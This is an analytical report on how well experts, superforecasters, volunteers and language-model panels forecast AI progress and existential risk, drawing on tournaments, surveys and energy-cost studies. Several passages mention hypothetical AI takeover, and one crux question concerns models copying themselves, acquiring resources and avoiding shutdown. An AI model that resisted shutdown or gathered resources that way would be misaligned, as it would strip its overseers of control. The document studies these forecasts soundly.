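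Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with a language model. They gave five copies of the model different roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, had another copy summarise the five answers, and let the five revise. On Murray's questions, a panel made from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5 points on average, less than the other humans did. A panel made from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points.

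Agreement between a panel and people does not show that either is right, so the experimenters also tried questions with known answers. They took published results on how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one result, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The panels' estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values and missed by about 5 points on average. Guessing the average of the other results would have missed by 12 to 20 points. This is impressive, but the panellists answered only once, so it is not evidence for or against revising. The task was also only to fill a gap in a table. When the experimenters hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation became negative on two of the three sets of results.

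The panels with several rounds had a weakness that matters more for forecasting. On another set of questions about cyberattacks, five roles played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points at first, and by 0.5 points after they had seen the summary. The same role played by two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Five copies of one model are therefore closer to one panellist than to five, and averaging them gains almost nothing. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different models, because a panel's final spread is too narrow, much as Dalkey had found with students.

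Schneider and Schramm tested whether revising improves actual forecasts. They gave groups of three language models 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, all since resolved. Each model forecast alone, read the other models' forecasts and reasons, then forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

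| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of identical models got slightly worse. The gain was small, raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% (a log loss of 0.501) to 61.8% (0.481). Only the first row's change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and the researchers ran four such tests without adjusting for it. The usual correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

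The extra information was meant to let the models learn from one another, but it did not significantly improve even the forecasts they made separately. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when panellists hold useful facts that the others lack. Schneider and Schramm also let the models revise only once.

Lorenz and Fritz's panels were more useful for finding badly worded questions. One question asked how large a ransom attackers would get if the victim paid. The briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and the average payment at $550,000. In both the GPT-5.1 and Claude panels, four of the five panellists multiplied the two, which gives the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Their written reasons revealed the misreading. After the experimenters reworded the question and reran it, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human experts' median at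 every level of AI ability.

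## Experts and forecasters paid to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US group run by Josh Rosenberg, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put domain experts and superforecasters into the same online discussions about threats to humanity and paid them to change one another's minds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Delphi panellists, by contrast, never speak to one another, and an organiser decides which of their reasons the others see.

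### Four stages and two kinds of pay

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes how the participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first forecast alone, then argued in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the fourth stage, everyone had a last chance to revise. There were 59 questions, and each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

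Organisers can pay people for accuracy if the answer arrives within two years, but not if the question is about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and early signs are hard to find. For outcomes after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. Those who best predicted the others' forecasts earned more. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

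Suppose the superforecasters' median forecast for some disaster turns out to be 0.4% and the experts' 3%. A participant who believes 20%, but predicts medians of 0.5% for the first group and 3% for the second, scores almost perfectly. An advantage of the method is that this participant has no reason to hide their own view. But they earn nothing for being right about the 20% unless they first persuade the others.

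Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risks. This favours the sceptics if such scores are an early sign of accuracy, and there is some evidence that they correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most people gave low estimates, this assumption would raise sceptics' scores and lower worried people's scores, regardless of who is right about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI did overestimate other people's forecasts of AI risk. In addition, the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

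### Forecasts after four months of argument

The table gives the final medians. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

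The institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues also report that neither side changed the other's views much. The two sides disagreed most about AI, although the people most and least worried about it largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions.

The superforecasters and AI experts might have disagreed about AI risk only because they disagreed about when very capable AI would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance. Among those who answered, assuming it raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts'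 median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

In the teams' summaries, people with low forecasts emphasized how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. People with higher forecasts replied that AI might design new pathogens or self-replicating machines.

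Someone could accept the Sahara argument completely and still expect AI to permanently take power from humanity, so months of argument about uncontacted tribes could not have settled how likely that outcome is. Carlsmith estimated its probability, but the tournament did not ask about it, probably because it is harder to define than a number of deaths.

### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues argue that careful reasoners who treated one another's opinions as evidence would have converged. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. But people who expect AI to become dangerous only once it passes some level of ability would also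 give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, even if they weighed the evidence fairly.

Participants have given a simpler account, that people argued less than the word "tournament" suggests. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, usually waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for the subject.

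Some of the forecasts were careless. One participant recalled people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Another said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member considered extinction impossible unless God chose to end the world.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked people to work on at least 15 of the 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought the AI progress of 2022 was hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely. McCluskey's main success was with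 someone who doubted that a machine could ever understand cause and effect. That objection weakened after McCluskey sent them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. A participant on the other side had a similar complaint, that most people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

The material that participants read may also have anchored their answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others did not want to go above the figures given by Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord. The experts also had closer ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

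Disappointed participants may have been more likely to write accounts like these, but that does not easily explain the dropout rates. The tournament is good evidence that paying people and giving them four months does not guarantee persuasion. It is weaker evidence about what a small, well-informed group could do.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each separately. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on those questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

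Individual participants did not beat either of the standard baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The baselines did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than belonging to either group did. The gain was about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend.

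This improvement from combining forecasts is not evidence that discussion helped, because the organisers could have taken a median after the first stage, when everyone had worked alone. Measuring the effect of discussion would require scoring each person's first and last forecasts on the same questions. The institute's summary compares groups of people and ways of combining their forecasts, but not the four stages.

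Arithmetic does limit how large the effect could have been. If a forecaster moves from p to p′ on a yes-or-no question with outcome o, the Brier score changes by

(p′ − o)² − (p − o)² = (p′ − p) × (p′ + p − 2o)

The last bracket always lies between −2 and 2, so the score can't change by more than twice the change in the forecast. Moving a forecast by two percentage points can raise or lower its score by at most 0.04, and usually by much less. If participants moved their short-range forecasts as little as their risk forecasts, the discussion can't have made them much more accurate.

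The two groups differed more clearly on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
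| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the forecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI because the outcomes weren't independent. All four followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are better described as one large surprise.

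The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

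More persuasion would not always have improved the forecasts. Suppose the experts had brought the superforecasters halfway to their own position on every question. The superforecasters' average probability for the four AI outcomes would have risen from 9.7% to about 17%, a clear improvement. But their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture would have become less accurate, moving from $4.50 to $4.00 and from 0.32 million to 0.46 million tonnes. Persuasion improves accuracy only if correct arguments move people more than incorrect ones do, and a forecaster in 2022 had no obvious way to tell where the experts' optimism was justified.

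The scores also don't help a reader decide whom to believe about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The least accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the most accurate quarter. The 38 short-range questions, many of them about quantities that change slowly, may be too few and too different from the long-range ones to show a connection.

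More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.008, both excellent. Either way, the question will do little to show which group judges AI better.

### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

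In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended the experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

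At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion caused only part of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

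Weak engagement is a poor explanation for the continued disagreement this time, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said there was no evidence that people who hardly converged in 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000. But the institute had chosen the sceptics because their estimates were low, so they were presumably harder to persuade than superforecasters picked at random.

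The participants mainly looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers should be expected to change each group's estimate of the risk the most. An answer could bring the two sides closer together or drive them further apart. Most of the questions were meant to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something before 2100. For each candidate question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would think the risk was after a "yes" and after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues used these numbers to calculate how much the answer should be expected to change one person's estimate of the risk and the gap between two people's estimates.

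One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%. Karger said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would be less worried if the deadline passed without one.

Even a good crux closes little of the gap, as the following example shows. The sceptic's figures are close to the real ones, and the worried participant's are invented. Suppose the worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives the finding a 40% chance. A "yes" would raise their estimate to 34% and a "no" would lower it to 19%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average to the original 25% (0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 19 = 25).

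| | Worried participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 250 |
| After "yes" | 34% | 1% | 33 | 34 |
| After "no" | 19% | 0.09% | 18.9 | 211 |

The sceptic, who is nearly certain of a "no", expects the gap to shrink to about 19 points. The worried participant expects it to stay almost unchanged, at about 24.5 points. If the chance of a "yes" is 20.5%, midway between their estimates of that chance, the expected gap is 21.8 points.

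People's estimates already account for what they expect to learn, so they can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. Each side expects only the other to move closer. If the two sides agree on how likely a "yes" is, the answer may change their estimates a great deal, but on average the gap between them stays the same, unless the answer might reverse which side is more worried. So a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the sides disagree about how likely a "yes" is, and on many near-term questions they did not disagree much. Even then, a question can be a strong crux for one side if the answer would change that side's estimate a great deal.

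For the median pair in the study, the METR question should be expected to cut the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The size of the reduction depends on the scale used. In the example, a "yes" widens the gap in percentage points but cuts the ratio between the two estimates from 250 to 34. Someone who cares whether the sceptic has begun to take the danger seriously would say that a "yes" had brought the two forecasters much closer.

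The most informative questions for the worried participants were mostly about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power harmfully. The worried group would also have changed its mind a good deal if major powers went to war, which might speed up investment in AI. Questions about economic effects and many milestones in AI ability, which fill most trajectory reports, were not very informative for either group. A reader who follows those milestones may learn how fast AI is advancing but have little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

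Another strong crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect their peers to be reacting to new information, though simple deference would produce the same result. If people are deferring, a group can share an opinion that none of its members would reach alone.

Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030. METR or another body could report the dangerous abilities at any time before then, but a "no" can't be final until the deadline, and in the example a "no" is the answer that narrows the gap in percentage points. The institute has also tried another way of finding cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who drew up simplified networks of questions in which each answer changes the probabilities of those that follow.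 This produced 75 questions.

Adversarial collaborations between scientists seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both theories had become more precise. These are the scientists' own accounts. But the scientists had new data at the end of the project, while the forecasters could only exchange reasons, most of which were already familiar to both sides.

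### Where the two sides agreed

The two groups agreed more on other questions. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 there would be AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity and a collapse in human wellbeing, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

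The two groups differed mostly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. Neither starting point could be scored as a forecast in 2030, which may be why the cruxes captured so little of the disagreement.

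Some sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are much too high. An official deciding whether to prepare for such risks would have learned more from that remark than from the gap between 0.12% and 20%. A survey that asked only about the next thousand years would have shown the two groups nearly agreeing.

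## Whether AI specialists forecast AI better than other people

The experts in the persuasion tournament forecast AI better than the superforecasters did but climate technology worse, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy overall. Energy costs are a cleaner test of how much specialist knowledge improves forecasts, because researchers have been asking energy specialists for cost forecasts since at least 2007, many of the target dates have passed, and the forecasts can be compared with those from a simple trend formula.

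### Energy specialists against a trend line

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took six energy technologies for which they had both specialists' forecasts and actual costs in 2019. They compared the specialists with four statistical models that used only past data. Some of the models apply Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

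C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total produced so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how fast cost falls. If each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, then after an eightfold increase, which is three doublings, a technology will cost 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original cost. Other models use a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

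Specialists and models both gave ranges meant to contain the actual cost nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the specialists' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But forecasts from both were too high for five of the six, because costs fell faster than either the specialists or the past data implied. Some of the specialists' ranges did contain the actual cost, and Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from six related technologies over at most ten years.

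One explanation for the specialists' errors is fear of embarrassment. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also discusses the possibility that specialists see the obstacles in their field too clearly and, like most people, are bad at imagining how small improvements add up.

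Specialists can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, so readers cannot correct their forecasts by always adjusting in one direction. Trancik and colleagues note that forecasters have expected too much of nuclear power. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting health technologies, cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies from the 1990s in which the panellists who rated themselves most knowledgeable were also the most optimistic.

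Researchers have tried to improve specialists' forecasts by briefing them on the policy, economic and social factors that shape a technology's future. In a pilot study, forecasters who read such briefings gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Wider ranges are better only if they contain the outcome more often, which takes years to find out.

The second way is to ask specialists about something they can judge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists how complex a technology's components are and how much each has to be customised. They used the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into likely rates of cost decline. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI report might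 be more useful for judging how hard a particular step is than for predicting the year it will happen.

### Todd's tally of 18 months

The nearest thing to a ranking of different groups' AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In it, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts came from his own article of March 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (including Todd), a survey of AI researchers and the public statements of company leaders.

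He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts behind this ranking.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, which was higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
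| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median 2054 | September 2026 |

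The researchers in the last row had all published at leading AI conferences, and they were wrong by 28 years. That month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. When he said so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

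Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, but on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A test on which AI systems score almost nothing can therefore be much closer to being solved than it looks.

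The general finding that people expected too little is hard to doubt when the forecast was 32% and the outcome was 94%. The ranking of the groups is less certain, because Todd was grading himself and wrote in October about forecasts that mostly ran to the end of December. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it couldn't be counted as a miss in October.

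Todd's choice of questions matters even more. Most of them concern test scores and revenue, which rose very fast. He mentions that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. A table of questions about those effects would have favoured the people who expect slow change.

An older set of forecasts shows that the mix of questions can affect whether forecasters appear biased. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions on which users of the forecasting website Metaculus had competed for prizes. The users underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no overall bias.

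The verdict on company leaders is also generous. Todd's rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Taking 18 months would be three times as long as forecast, a larger error, as a ratio, than the superforecasters made on revenue. The leaders also know about models that their companies have not yet released, so their statements may have been as much reports of existing work as forecasts.

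### Volunteers who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that asked people to forecast the coming year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and only about 15% reported more than five years of experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

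| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
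| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The volunteers' forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five tests and beat a forecast of "no change" on all five. They missed on Cybench partly because some of the volunteers thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

The volunteers' revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. That would still have been much too low, because revenue grew 4.8 times. They also expected public concern about technology to be about three times what it was. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same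 pattern among AI forecasters generally, who have done well on what AI systems can do and worse on politics, economics and culture.

Ajeya Cotra, who had commented on both *AI 2027* and the RAND study, came third among the forecasters, so at least one reviewer of those reports has a measured record of accurate AI forecasts over one year. But beliefs about the longer term did not predict accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the rest, yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think that test scores are weak evidence of when it will replace workers. Eli Lifland and the more sceptical Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about how strong that evidence is.

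The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The volunteers' median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score over these questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, mostly because of the low forecast on the weapons question.

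### A threshold that AI had already passed

For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, posted in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of them predicted it would happen after 2030, but an AI system had already done it.

This was an error about the present, and neither knowledge of viruses nor a good forecasting record prevented it. Someone who had recently run the test could have quickly corrected all 68 people. A reviewer of an AI report who knows what the newest systems can do may therefore add more than a more distinguished reviewer who last looked a year ago.

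### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys of 339 experts about AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament on world events.

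In the first surveys, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would help with 18% of American working hours, compared with the public's 10%, and would score 75% on FrontierMath, compared with the public's 50%. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress. Forecasts hardly differed between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, but they did differ between individuals. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

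Most of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already overtaken some of the forecasts. By September 2026 it had passed the experts' FrontierMath figure for 2030, more than four years early. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one. The median expert said 60%, a quarter said over 81% and another quarter under 30%. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as a "yes", the median forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, while the most confident quarter score under 0.04 and the least confident over 0.49. The 0.16 looks respectable only because the deadline was so distant, and it takes no account of the answer arriving 14 years early.

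Experts also underestimated AI progress on a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

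In 2025 the institute asked the panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. It asked again nine months later, and by the spring of 2026 their expectations had risen a little.

| Group | Mean in 2025 | Mean in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
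| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. If the later forecasts are better informed, the experts' first forecasts were more accurate, but only by about a third of a point. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more. The two groups almost traded places on when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century.

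The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for the length of the longest software task that AI systems would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

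The median expert's answer of 3.4 hours matches the trend from 2019 to 2025, when task length doubled every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours grows to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, in the 8.4 months from 20 April to the end of December. If task length doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Lifland had recently adopted, the answer is about 5.5 hours. Todd had forecast six. The panellists may have reached 3.4 in other ways, but many of them seem to have still been using the old trend after two years of faster growth.

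### How many independent opinions twenty reviewers provide

People who offer to comment on a report like *AI 2027* usually already follow AI closely, and many of them expect fast progress. The AI Digest's volunteers are reasonably representative of this group. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, while the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put the same milestone at 2047.

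This leaning helped in 2025. The volunteers' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was almost exactly right, while the eminent panel, asked months later, expected much slower progress. But the size of the volunteer group, 421 people, did not make its forecast accurate. If progress had slowed, most of them would have been wrong in the same direction, and asking another 421 subscribers would not have helped.

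The size of this effect depends on the correlation r between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if they always err alike. Suppose n reviewers each estimate a date, and each one's error has variance σ². The variance of their total error is the sum of n individual variances, nσ², and a term rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of reviewers. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in their average:

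σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the reviewers were independent, m of them would give an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 reviewers with r = 0.3, this is 20/(1 + 5.7) = 20/6.7, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
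| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When reviewers' errors have correlation r, the average of their forecasts can never be more accurate than the average from 1/r independent reviewers, however many reviewers there are. If each reviewer's date is typically wrong by four years, the average of 20 independent reviewers' dates would typically be wrong by 0.9 years. With r = 0.3 it would typically be wrong by 2.3 years, and adding 80 more reviewers would reduce that only to 2.2.

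Nobody has measured r for the reviewers of AI reports, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but Prieto's results are consistent with a value of about that size. The Metaculus questions had about 25 to 100 forecasters each, and those with more forecasters did not have better scores. With r = 0.3, 25 forecasters are equivalent to 3.05 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 3.26, a difference too small to notice.

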